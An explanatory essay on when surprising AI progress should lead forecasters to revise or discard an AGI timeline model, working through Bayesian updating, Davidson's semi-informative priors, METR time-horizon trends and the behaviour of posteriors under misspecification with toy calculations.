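# When surprising AI progress should make forecasters discard a timeline model

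## Timeline models, surprise and misspecification

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Forecasters usually predict its arrival by assigning probabilities to a range of dates. A timeline model is a set of assumptions they use to calculate those probabilities, either for AGI or for a related milestone such as the full automation of programming. When AI progress takes a course that was very unlikely under the model, a forecaster can keep the model and update its probabilities on the new evidence, or conclude that the model is wrong.

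Timeline models differ a good deal in their assumptions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, covers expert surveys, prediction markets, models built on the growth of computing power, and extrapolations of measured trends. Surveys and markets collect people's judgments but not the reasoning behind them, so there may be no explicit model to discard. Forecasts also depend as much on the milestone as on the method. In the large survey of AI researchers that the review cites, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labor was 2116.

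Tom Davidson published an explicit model in 2021 that assumes almost nothing about how AI works. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains it in plain terms. In the simplest version, each calendar year since 1956, when the field of AI began, counts as one attempt at building AGI, and every attempt has the same unknown chance of success. Each year without AGI lowers the estimate of that chance. Davidson's central estimate was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036. Among the model's weaknesses, he listed that it keeps the chance per attempt constant and doesn't account for how close current systems are to AGI. Ajeya Cotra had taken the opposite approach, using an analogy with the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI.

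The quantity most widely used in trend extrapolation is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. If that continued, it would reach one working month (167 hours) around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval covers noise in the measurements and some choices of method. It leaves out the possibility that the trend itself changes and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work,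 which together accounted for most of the uncertainty that Kwa and his co-authors had.

### Prior, likelihood and Bayes' rule

A forecaster who wants to learn from evidence starts with several hypotheses, for instance several possible rates of progress. The probability that each one holds before the evidence comes in is its prior. The probability that a hypothesis gave to what then happened is its likelihood (a probability density, if the observation is a measurement on a continuous scale). Bayes' rule combines the two:

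$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}$$

Here *H* is one hypothesis, *E* is the evidence, and the sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis in the model. The left side is the posterior, the probability of *H* given the evidence. Suppose the model has two hypotheses with equal prior probabilities, and the evidence had a 30% probability under one and 10% under the other. Their posteriors are then 75% and 25%.

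The denominator in Bayes' rule is the probability that the model as a whole gave to the evidence. Here, a surprise is an observation to which the model gave a very low probability. Because Bayes' rule divides by this probability, the posteriors alone don't show whether the evidence was surprising. If the two hypotheses had given the evidence probabilities of 0.3% and 0.1%, the posteriors would still be 75% and 25%.

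### Misspecification

The rule is a sound guide when one of the hypotheses is true. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) defines this condition as correct specification, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters describes the process that generated the data. If no setting does, the model is misspecified. This definition applies whether an outlier is a fault in the data or a sign that the model lacks a component that would have produced it.

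In an ordinary model with a fixed, finite set of parameters, the influence of a poor prior fades as data accumulate, so a forecaster who began with lopsided weights will recover. More data generally do not fix a misspecified model. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) explain in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that updating can only shift belief among possibilities that had some probability at the start.

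Under a strict reading of the definition, nearly every model is misspecified. Gelman and Shalizi write that all the models in use in social science are false, and that with enough data an analyst could reject any of them. The same is surely true of models that forecast AI. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a timeline model resembles the real process closely enough, in the respects that matter, for its dates to be reliable, rather than whether it is misspecified at all. A model with the wrong error distribution might still give decent dates, but one with the wrong growth curve probably won't.

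### A toy forecast

For example, a forecaster assigns a prior of one half to each of two hypotheses, that AI's time horizon doubles every 12 months and that it doubles every 7 months. After a year, the forecaster measures how far the horizon has grown. The measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, so about 95% of measurements land within one doubling of the truth.

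| | Doublings in the year | A one-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 12-month candidate | 1 | 2 hours |
| 7-month candidate | 1.71 | about 3 hours 17 minutes |
| Observed | 3 | 8 hours |

The observation lies outside the 95% range of both candidates. It is nearer to the 7-month candidate, so Bayes' rule will favor that one, but a forecaster who has just seen three doublings has reason to doubt a rate of 1.71 a year. The rule compares the two candidates only with each other. It can't account for the possibility that both are wrong unless the forecaster has included that possibility beforehand as a further candidate, called the catch-all hypothesis.

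These numbers are plausible. Kwa and his co-authors measured a doubling time of seven months. Three doublings a year means one every four months. Using only models from 2024, they found a doubling time of 143 days, or about two and a half doublings a year.

Real measurements can be much noisier than those in the toy example, which affects how much to read into a surprise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a time horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, against about two in the toy example, largely because the test suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. The error in the growth rate may be smaller than this suggests. Kwa and his co-authors point out that an unusually easy or hard set of tasks pushes every model's estimate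 in the same direction, so they are more confident in the growth rate than in any single horizon.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Three doublings in a year could be a modest gain in one part of the range and a large one in another. A forecaster facing a real surprise would want to rule out this explanation before concluding that the growth model is wrong. The toy example assumes that its stated error is exactly right and that every doubling counts the same.

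### Three responses to a surprise

The least demanding response is to shift probability among the hypotheses already in the model. In the toy example, this means only moving weight from the 12-month candidate to the 7-month one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did this on a larger scale in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used a METR report to estimate that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November. As one response, the group kept the model and all its parameter distributions unchanged, and applied Bayes' rule by simulating many trajectories of AI progress and retaining only those that matched the new estimate.

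A forecaster can also change an input, a number supplied from outside the model. In the toy model, replacing "7 months" with "4 months" fits the observation perfectly, but only because the forecaster picked the number after seeing the answer. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) made two such changes in April. Its milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively, after new models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A formal update on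 the same measurements would also have shortened the doubling time. But the measured trend has no direct bearing on what horizon the milestone requires, so that change rests on Kokotajlo's judgment.

The most drastic response is to reject the model's structure, the assumptions that no choice of inputs can alter. Both candidates in the toy example assume that the time horizon doubles at a steady rate. A forecaster might instead assume that growth speeds up as AI takes over more of AI research, or might decide that the time horizon is a poor measure of the distance to AGI. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had doubts of both kinds about its own model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added that people disagreed strongly about how far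 the trend should bend upward, which led to very different dates. They proposed two other ways of anchoring that part of the model, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on revenue. They kept the rest of the structure, so a forecaster can reject part of a model's structure without discarding all of it.

Whether something counts as an input or as part of a model's structure depends partly on convention. Gelman and Shalizi include the prior in "the model" along with the likelihood, and hold that both can be tested, so by their definition even a new prior makes a new model. For a forecaster, the practical difference is which parts of the old model stay in use after the change.

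### What depends on the choice

Suppose the toy forecaster starts from a horizon of one hour and asks when it will reach 167 hours, the working month that Kwa and his co-authors used. After the surprising year the horizon is eight hours, if the measurement is right, and 4.4 doublings remain. Those would take 4.4 years at the 12-month rate and a little over two and a half years at the 7-month rate. Updating can move the forecast anywhere between those two figures but never below the lower one, however many fast years follow. At the pace just observed, the remaining doublings would take about a year and a half. A forecaster who updates still assumes that doubling is steady and that one of the two rates is correct, and every forecast date depends on both assumptions.

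The forecasts made in November 2026 vary by a similar amount. Lifland and his co-authors were by then forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Their filtered model gave a median of February 2027. A simpler extrapolation gave July or September 2027, depending on how it treated uncertainty in the parameters, and another extrapolation, based on the speed-up that staff reported in their own work, gave mid-2028. The same surprise prompted all of this work, but the earliest and latest dates are more than a year apart.

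A forecaster who discards a timeline model's structure loses the basis for the dates it produced, including the reassuring ones, and has to find another. Evidence that a model is wrong seldom shows what would be right. Gelman and Shalizi give the example of Newtonian physics at the start of the twentieth century, when physicists could see from several anomalies that something had to change, well before relativity and quantum mechanics were available to replace it. Physicists could go on using Newton's laws for bridges in the meantime. Someone who has to decide this year how fast to prepare for AGI has no such well-tested set of uses to fall back on, and will end up using some distribution over dates, even if nobody has written it down.

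The forecaster also can't wait for AGI to settle the matter, because the forecast would be useless by then. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to calibrate its methods. The forecaster can therefore test the model only on its shorter-range predictions, such as next year's time horizon. Comparing these predictions with what happened is called a predictive check. The RAND review also advises decision-makers to choose observable triggers for reassessment in advance. Its examples include AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI doing more than half of AI research. According to the review, either development would mean that the assumptions behind the longer timelines need revision.

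## How a prior over AGI dates updates from the inside

Davidson's 2021 model is a convenient example of ordinary updating because readers can check most of its arithmetic by hand. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, which funds work on the risks of advanced AI. He asked what a person could reasonably believe about AGI after going into isolation in 1956 and learning each year only how much time, labor and computing power had gone into AI research and whether anyone had built AGI yet. His definition also required AGI to cost no more than a human doing the same work.

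Davidson called the resulting distribution a semi-informative prior, though it is a prior only relative to the evidence he left out. In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy report, he grants that it is technically a posterior, since it already reflects that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020.

### Trials and failures

Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* attempts without a success, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) probability of success. If each year of AI research counts as one attempt, there were 64 failures between 1956 and 2020. The chance of AGI in the following year is 1/66, and the chance by the end of 2036 is 20%.

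But the rule gives absurd results for the early years. It implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. It becomes 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Davidson kept the general approach but let the forecaster choose four inputs.

The first-trial probability, 1/γ, is the chance that the very first attempt succeeds. The number of virtual successes, α, sets how firmly the forecaster holds to that initial estimate. (The name comes from treating the prior as a record of imaginary earlier attempts.) The regime start-time is the date from which failures count as evidence, usually 1956, and the trial definition says what one attempt consists of. After *n* failures, the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds is

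$$E(p) = \frac{1}{\gamma + n/\alpha}$$

Here *p* is the true chance of success per trial. The model holds *p* constant, so only the forecaster's estimate of it falls. Laplace's rule is the special case where γ = 2 and α = 1.

Suppose a forecaster starts with an estimate of 1/100 for the yearly chance of success and then sees 100 years of failure. With one virtual success in the prior, the estimate falls to 1/200. With a tenth of a virtual success it falls to 1/1100, and with ten it falls only to 1/110. Davidson found both extremes unreasonable. If the yearly chance really were 1/100, a century of failure would still happen about 37% of the time, which is surprising enough to lower the estimate but not drastically. He preferred to set α, the number of virtual successes, between 0.5 and 1.

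The first-trial probability matters more than any other input, and Davidson had only weak evidence about it. He listed 11 major achievements of science and engineering, which had taken a median of 75 years. He also considered how rarely a technology transforms work and society, which suggested a ceiling of about 1/130 a year, and how often mathematicians settle notable conjectures, which suggested about 1/170. He chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. In the comments on his Effective Altruism Forum post, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, he told a commenter that knowing AGI hadn't arrived might have influenced this range. If it did, the model counts the same failure in both the prior and the update, and the probabilities it forecasts are too low.

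With α = 1 the formulas become very simple. Write β for γ − 1. If the first *j* − 1 trials have failed, the chance that trial *j* fails too is (β + *j* − 1)/(β + *j*). Multiplying these fractions together, each denominator cancels the next numerator, so the chance that *n* trials all fail is

$$P(n \text{ failures}) = \frac{\beta}{\beta + n}$$

After *n* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(β + *n* + *m*). Davidson's central value gives β = 299, so the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%.

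Under this formula, the past failures cap the probability of AGI by 2036 at 16/80, or 20%, however optimistic the starting point. But they barely change a pessimistic forecast. A first-trial probability of 1/1000 gives 1.5%, compared with 1.6% for a 16-year period with no failures before it. Anyone who used this model to argue that AGI by 2036 was very unlikely was therefore relying almost entirely on a prior belief that AGI is hard to build, rather than on the decades of failure.

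Davidson also tried counting research effort instead of years. When a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, his central estimate for 2036 rises to 8%. When it is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system, the estimate rises to 15%. Both quantities were growing fast, so the same period contains more trials. His overall figure of 8% comes from a weighted mixture of all three definitions, with some weight on AGI being impossible.

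### Updating the weights on several priors

A forecaster who can't choose between first-trial probabilities can spread weight over several of them. This is a hyperprior, a prior over priors, and the forecaster updates its weights with Bayes' rule. One of Davidson's examples gives equal weight to 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, with α = 1 and a start date of 1956.

| First-trial probability | β | Probability of 64 failures | Weight in 1956 | Weight in 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
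|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 9/73 = 12.3% | 33.3% | 7.4% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 99/163 = 60.7% | 33.3% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 999/1063 = 94.0% | 33.3% | 56% | 1.5% |

Because the starting weights are equal, each new weight is that row's probability of 64 failures divided by the sum of all three probabilities, 1.67. The new weights lower the forecast for 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%, mainly because the most optimistic prior has lost most of its weight.

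The three probabilities average 56%, so under this mixture, 64 years without AGI was slightly more likely than not. The weights still moved a good deal because, as in the toy forecast, Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another.

Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, then worked out an example that shows why it isn't. A button either has a 50% chance of making a sound at each press or can never make one. Someone who gives the two possibilities equal weight should think there is at least a 50% chance that the button stays silent forever. But if they never revise the weights, every press has a 25% chance of making a sound, so the chance of silence over three presses is 0.75³, or 42%. Three silent presses can't be less likely than endless silence. Revising the weights after each silent press removes the contradiction.

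### The weight on "AGI is impossible"

Every prior discussed so far implies that AGI will arrive eventually if research inputs keep growing. Davidson therefore also gave some initial weight to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. If that hypothesis is true, every attempt is certain to fail, so its weight rises with each year that passes without AGI. How fast it rises depends on the other hypotheses the forecaster included.

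A forecaster might start with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible and put the other 80% on a model with a first-trial probability of 1/300. Under that model, the 64 failures have a probability of 299/363, or 82%, so the probability of impossibility rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82), or 23%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the failures have a probability of only 12%, and the probability of impossibility rises to 67%.

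| First-trial probability | Weight on "impossible" in 2020 | AGI by 2036, starting from 0% on "impossible" | AGI by 2036, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

In the last column, greater initial optimism raises the forecast up to a point, then lowers it. A forecaster who thought AGI would be easy, but allowed that it might be impossible, must conclude from 64 failures that it probably is impossible. Replacing the 1/10 prior with Laplace's rule raises the weight on impossibility to over 90% and lowers the forecast for 2036 to under 2%.

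Davidson found such large shifts implausible. He took them as a strong reason to choose first-trial probabilities below 1/20 and a weak reason to stay below 1/100. Bayes' rule can't supply this kind of reason. Davidson used judgment from outside the model to decide that its output was wrong, then went back and changed an input. His judgment seems sound, since six decades is a short time to establish that a technology can never exist.

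### Five more years without AGI

Davidson acknowledged that the model's near-term probabilities are too high because it ignores how far the AI of 2020 was from AGI. He suggested a crude correction for anyone who was sure AGI wouldn't arrive by 2025: count the years until then as failures in advance. This lowers his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

That looks like a lot to learn from five failures, but most of the fall has nothing to do with learning. The simplest version of the model, with calendar-year trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, makes this easy to see:

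- After 64 failures, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years is 16/379, or 4.22%.
- With the same 64 failures but only 11 years to go, it is 11/374, or 2.94%.
- With 69 failures and 11 years to go, it is 11/379, or 2.90%.

The shorter window accounts for 1.28 percentage points of the fall and the lesson of the extra failures for 0.04.

Davidson didn't break down the fall in his central estimate by cause, but the formula accounts for most of it, even though the estimate mixes several versions of the model. If α = 1 and trials are spread evenly over the years, five more years of failure cut any forecast for 2036 to 11/16 of its previous value, whatever β is. That would bring 8.0% down to 5.5%. The remaining 0.9 points of the fall come from shifts in the weights and from trials being concentrated in the early years. The timing of the trials probably explains most of this remainder, because five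 failures change the weights very little.

### Evidence on which the model is silent

Davidson deliberately excluded anything about the methods and achievements of AI research, including extrapolations of progress, comparisons between AI and human abilities, and the opinions of AI researchers. As a result, a year that produces an AI just short of AGI counts as a failed trial, the same as a year in which nothing worked.

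In the calendar-year version with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in the following year falls from 1/364 at the end of 2020 to 1/369 at the end of 2025. If the forecaster started with 20% on AGI being impossible, that weight rises from 23.3% to 23.5% over the same five years. Time horizons rose steeply during roughly this period, but the model doesn't use them.

The versions that count researchers or computing power do respond to a boom in AI, but only as an increase in effort, which means more chances of success in future and more failures to date. Davidson listed this as a drawback of his researcher-based versions, which don't account for what an influx of researchers implies about progress. He noted that people were joining the field partly because earlier research had gone well.

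Davidson's model assigns probabilities only to arrival dates. The toy forecast assigned a low probability to its three doublings, but Davidson's model assigns none to a time horizon of two hours in 2025, so there is no likelihood to use in Bayes' rule.

To use such evidence, a forecaster has to add an assumption about how progress relates to AGI's arrival. For example, someone might judge that the progress of the early 2020s was five times as likely if AGI was coming by 2036 as if it wasn't. Bayes' rule would then raise their probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 30%. Someone who thinks the progress was equally likely either way stays at 8%. The two forecasts differ only because of the added assumption, so if one later turns out badly, the fault may lie in that assumption and not in Davidson's prior. Impressive progress short of AGI therefore can't refute the model by itself.

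Very little else could refute it either. The version with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gave AGI about a 1.4% chance of arriving before the end of 2025, so its arrival by then would have counted against that version. Delay is a far weaker test, because under the same version the chance of continued failure drops to 5% only after about 5,700 years.

Davidson presented the prior as a starting point and sketched how other evidence should move it. He thought the gap between current AI and AGI should lower the probability for the next few years, while expert surveys and Cotra's work on computing requirements should raise it for the coming decades. He also wrote that a framework like his is less useful when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. Time horizons are an attempt at such a measure for AI. A forecaster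 in 2026 can therefore set the semi-informative prior aside because better evidence has become available, without claiming that events have proved it wrong.

### Whether the shape of the distribution matters

In a LessWrong discussion of the Epoch AI explainer, one commenter called it unreasonable to assume a constant chance of success per trial for any specific invention. The commenter argued that inventors in ancient Greece had no chance of making an electric light bulb, and that success became likely only once the necessary science and materials existed. Another replied that Edison found a working filament largely by trying thousands of materials. But Edison's search came near the end of a much longer history, so it supports assuming a constant chance over a few years, not over the whole life of a project.

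Davidson agreed that the assumption is unrealistic but argued that it makes little difference. He thought the forecast depends mainly on how hard AGI seemed at the outset, how much the failures should change that impression, and how fast research inputs will grow. With these held fixed, he expected any other reasonable distribution to change the probability for 2036 by less than a factor of two.

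He tested this with a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes early success very unlikely. He set it to give the same chance of AGI within the first 100 years as the original model. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with 100. In another test, he did not let the yearly chance of success fall, which raises the 4.2% forecast to 5.2%. For a first-trial probability of 1/100, the same change raises the forecast from 8.9% to 15%, still within a factor of two.

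Davidson called the argument inconclusive, and it has a known exception. The framework can't sensibly express a belief that AGI will almost certainly exist by a particular point. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI needs at least 10²⁰ computing operations and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. If each tenfold increase is a trial, the model puts more than half the probability below 10²³, near the bottom of the range. He recommended a different distribution for such cases.

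The argument also works only if the forecaster does not know how far research has come. The model with several achievements gives similar answers to the original because it assumes nothing about how many remain, and there might be only one. Davidson calculated that if one achievement remains after 64 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of completing it by 2036. If three independent ones remain, the chance of completing them all is 0.8%. Knowing whether one or three remained would thus change the forecast by a factor of 25, far more than any of the changes in shape.

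### Halpern's objection

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist and one of three academics who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, thought the estimate about as reasonable as any other single number but objected to using a single number at all. Someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about the coin may both put the chance of heads at one half. Halpern wanted a set of weighted probability distributions instead. He noted that Davidson's hyperprior comes close to this, but that Davidson then averages everything into one figure, which discards the information about confidence.

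Halpern also worried about unknown unknowns. He suspected that ten smart people would think of relevant factors Davidson had missed. For instance, a government might turn against AI research, or a country might attack a rival that seemed close to AGI. Either event would change the chance of success per trial, which the model holds constant.

Davidson replied that a single averaged probability is adequate for someone who wants to maximize expected value, and that he had wanted to begin with the simplest analysis. He agreed that other decision rules could give different advice, and gave the example of whether to invest in AI safety research. Investing is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. AGI is near in one of five equally weighted distributions, so the expected value of investing is 0.6, against 1 for not investing. But the largest possible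 regret, meaning the shortfall from the better choice, is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing. Halpern's preferred rule, which minimizes the worst weighted regret, therefore favors investing.

The coin example is a stronger objection to the headline figure of 8% than to the model behind it. The model uses the number of virtual successes to represent how firmly a forecaster holds an estimate, but the 8% figure leaves this out. Two forecasters who both start at 1/100 can end up at 1/1100 and 1/110 after the same century of failure, depending on how firmly they held that estimate.

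The point about unknown unknowns is harder to answer. Davidson accepted that his report probably left such considerations out, and said readers should treat it as one perspective, not a comprehensive analysis. Halpern's weighted set wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because it too contains only the distributions somebody thought to include. A forecaster has to either include a war or a ban on AI research as a separate hypothesis or cover it with the probability reserved for possibilities nobody has modeled.

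## What updating does when every candidate is wrong

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another, so a high posterior means only that a hypothesis did better than its rivals. Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, writes that the posterior shows which parameter values are "less bad" than the others, but not whether the least bad are any good.

### The Bayes factor in the toy forecast

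The toy forecaster began with equal priors on two candidates, one predicting 1 doubling of the time horizon in a year and the other 1.71, and then measured 3. With a standard error of 0.5 doublings, the measurement is 4 standard deviations above the 12-month candidate's prediction and 2.57 above the 7-month candidate's. The height of a normal curve *z* standard deviations from its center is proportional to exp(−*z*²/2), so the Bayes factor in favor of the 7-month candidate is

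$$\frac{e^{-2.57^2/2}}{e^{-4^2/2}} \approx e^{4.69} \approx 109$$

This raises the probability of the 7-month candidate from 50% to 99%, even though three or more doublings had only about a 0.5% chance under that candidate. The probability rises because the result was even less likely under the 12-month candidate, at about 0.003%.

The 99% also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the measurement error. The tails of a normal curve fall so fast that a candidate only slightly farther from the measurement has a much lower likelihood. Jewson warns that small changes to a model's tails can greatly change inferences, because the logarithm of a likelihood falls without limit as the likelihood approaches zero. A traditional remedy is a distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's *t*. If the toy forecaster uses a *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale, the Bayes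 factor drops from 109 to 3.9, and the 7-month candidate ends up at 80%. The probability of three or more doublings under that candidate is then about 4%, so the result is also much less surprising. Before relying on a large Bayes factor from one surprising measurement, a forecaster should ask how well anyone knows the size and shape of its error.

### Convergence on the closest candidate

Suppose the time horizon really does double three times a year and the forecaster keeps measuring it. The result depends on how far each candidate is from the truth, which statisticians measure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

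$$D(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta) = \int p^*(x)\,\ln\frac{p^*(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\,dx$$

Here *p*\* is the probability density of the process that generates the data, and *p*θ is the density under a candidate. The divergence is the average of log(*p*\*/*p*θ) over the outcomes that the real process produces. It is zero only if the candidate matches the process, and it is large if the candidate gives very low probabilities to outcomes that happen often.

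For two normal curves with the same spread, the divergence is the squared gap between their centers divided by twice the variance. This is 8 for the 12-month candidate and 3.3 for the 7-month one, and the difference, 4.7, is the logarithm of the Bayes factor of 109. In general, each independent observation shifts the logarithm of the odds between two candidates by the difference between their divergences, on average. Three years in a row with three measured doublings each would multiply the odds in favor of the 7-month candidate by about 1.3 million, even though the chance of three results that high under that candidate would be about one in eight million.

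Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, established the general result. Under certain conditions, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended it to models with infinitely many parameters and worked out how fast the concentration happens. Their main theorem has four conditions:

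- The observations are independent draws from a single unchanging process.
- The closest candidate is at a finite divergence, so it doesn't treat as impossible anything that can happen.
- The prior puts enough probability near that candidate.
- The set of candidates isn't too complex for the amount of data.

Time horizon data fit the first condition poorly. Estimates for successive AI models use many of the same tasks, so their errors are correlated, and the growth rate itself may be changing. A forecaster who treats the estimates as independent will become confident too quickly.

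"Closest" also means closest to the data the forecaster has, not to the actual date of AGI. A steady exponential and an accelerating curve might fit five years of time horizons almost equally well but imply AGI dates a decade apart. The posterior would put more weight on whichever curve fits the past slightly better, even if the other gives a more accurate date.

Berk showed that the posterior need not converge when two false candidates are equally close to the truth. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied this case because biologists kept getting suspiciously high probabilities for particular evolutionary trees. They found that with large datasets, Bayesian model selection tends to support one of the equally wrong models with near certainty and reject the others. If one model is slightly less wrong, the method eventually favors it, but can become overconfident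 before it becomes reliable.

The toy forecast can reproduce this. If the true doubling time is about 8.8 months, yearly growth is exactly halfway between the two candidates' predictions. The odds then drift at random, and the typical size of the drift grows with the square root of the number of measurements. After 16 yearly measurements, there is a 42% chance that one candidate has a posterior above 99%, and either candidate is equally likely to be the favored one. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar behavior in prominent applications in economics and neuroscience. In those applications, the probabilities often concentrate on one model when other measures of fit don't strongly favor any, and a moderate change in the data can move them to another.

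### Why the shrinking uncertainty misleads

Many forecasters would allow a continuous range of growth rates instead of two, but this doesn't prevent false confidence if they are wrong about something else. Suppose a forecaster assumes that the growth rate is constant but could have any value, then measures 1, 2, 3 and 4 doublings in four successive years. With the same measurement error as before, the 95% credible interval for the yearly rate runs from about 2 to 3. Four measurements of exactly 2.5 would have given the same interval, because its width depends only on the assumed error and the number of measurements. Growth is plainly accelerating and might reach five doublings the next year, but each new measurement still narrows the interval around a constant rate.

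The narrowing reflects growing certainty about which constant rate fits best and leaves out any doubt about whether a constant rate fits at all. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) describes the general problem, in which confidence in an incorrect model increases as data accumulate.

The interval can be too narrow even when the best candidate is right about the quantity of interest. Jewson explains that the width of a misspecified posterior depends on the noise the model assumes, whereas the estimate's real error depends on the actual noise. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data* (2026) gives a worked example in which the actual noise has four times the assumed spread. The posterior still centers on the correct value in the long run, but its 95% interval contains that value only about 56% of the time.

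### A regression that more data made worse

The convergence result at least implies that a forecaster will end up with the best candidate available. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a simple problem in which updating can fail to do this at realistic sample sizes.

Their simplest example generates each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, *X* is a random number between −1 and 1, and *Y* is normally distributed noise with mean zero. On tails, both *X* and *Y* are exactly zero, so the best prediction of *Y* is always zero. The candidates are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, each with the same amount of noise at every value of *X*. They include the correct flat line, and the prior gives it substantial weight. The only false assumption is that the noise is constant, since half of the points have none.

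Although those noiseless points lie exactly on the correct line, the posterior moved to more and more complicated polynomials as the sample grew. With 100 points, the averaged curve wiggled well away from zero and predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at zero, ordinary Bayesian updating worked very well.

This happens because a mixture of candidates can approximate a pattern that no single candidate can have, with little noise at *X* = 0 and a lot elsewhere. It can do this by combining many complicated curves that agree near zero and disagree elsewhere. The mixture therefore gives the data a higher probability than the best single candidate does, even though the individual curves are poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. In a related experiment, the mixture had such a large advantage after about 90 observations that, if the model and prior had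 been right, the probability of an advantage that large would have been below one in ten trillion.

That experiment had 50 input variables, only four of which mattered, and updating did recover at very large sample sizes. With 100 variables, recovery took far longer. When the model was correct, the extra variables did no harm. Grünwald and van Ommen's results suggest that updating would fail forever with infinitely many variables, but they didn't prove it. They admit that they chose the example to be "evil", but they cite later work in which their remedy clearly beat ordinary updating on several real datasets.

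The toy forecast has only two fixed candidates, so it is too simple to go wrong in this way. A timeline model with dozens of adjustable parameters and a few years of data is more like the regression. Forecasters who use such a model can't assume that adding more elaborate growth curves is harmless, or that they will have enough data for the theorem's long-run result to hold before AGI arrives.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

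Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to make each observation count for less. Instead of multiplying the prior by the likelihood, the forecaster multiplies it by the likelihood raised to a power *w* between 0 and 1:

$$\pi_w(\theta \mid y) \propto \pi(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)^w$$

Statisticians call the result a tempered or power posterior. A power of 1 gives ordinary updating, and a power of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. In the toy forecast, a power of 0.3 reduces the Bayes factor from 109 to about 4.1, which gives the 7-month candidate a probability of about 80%.

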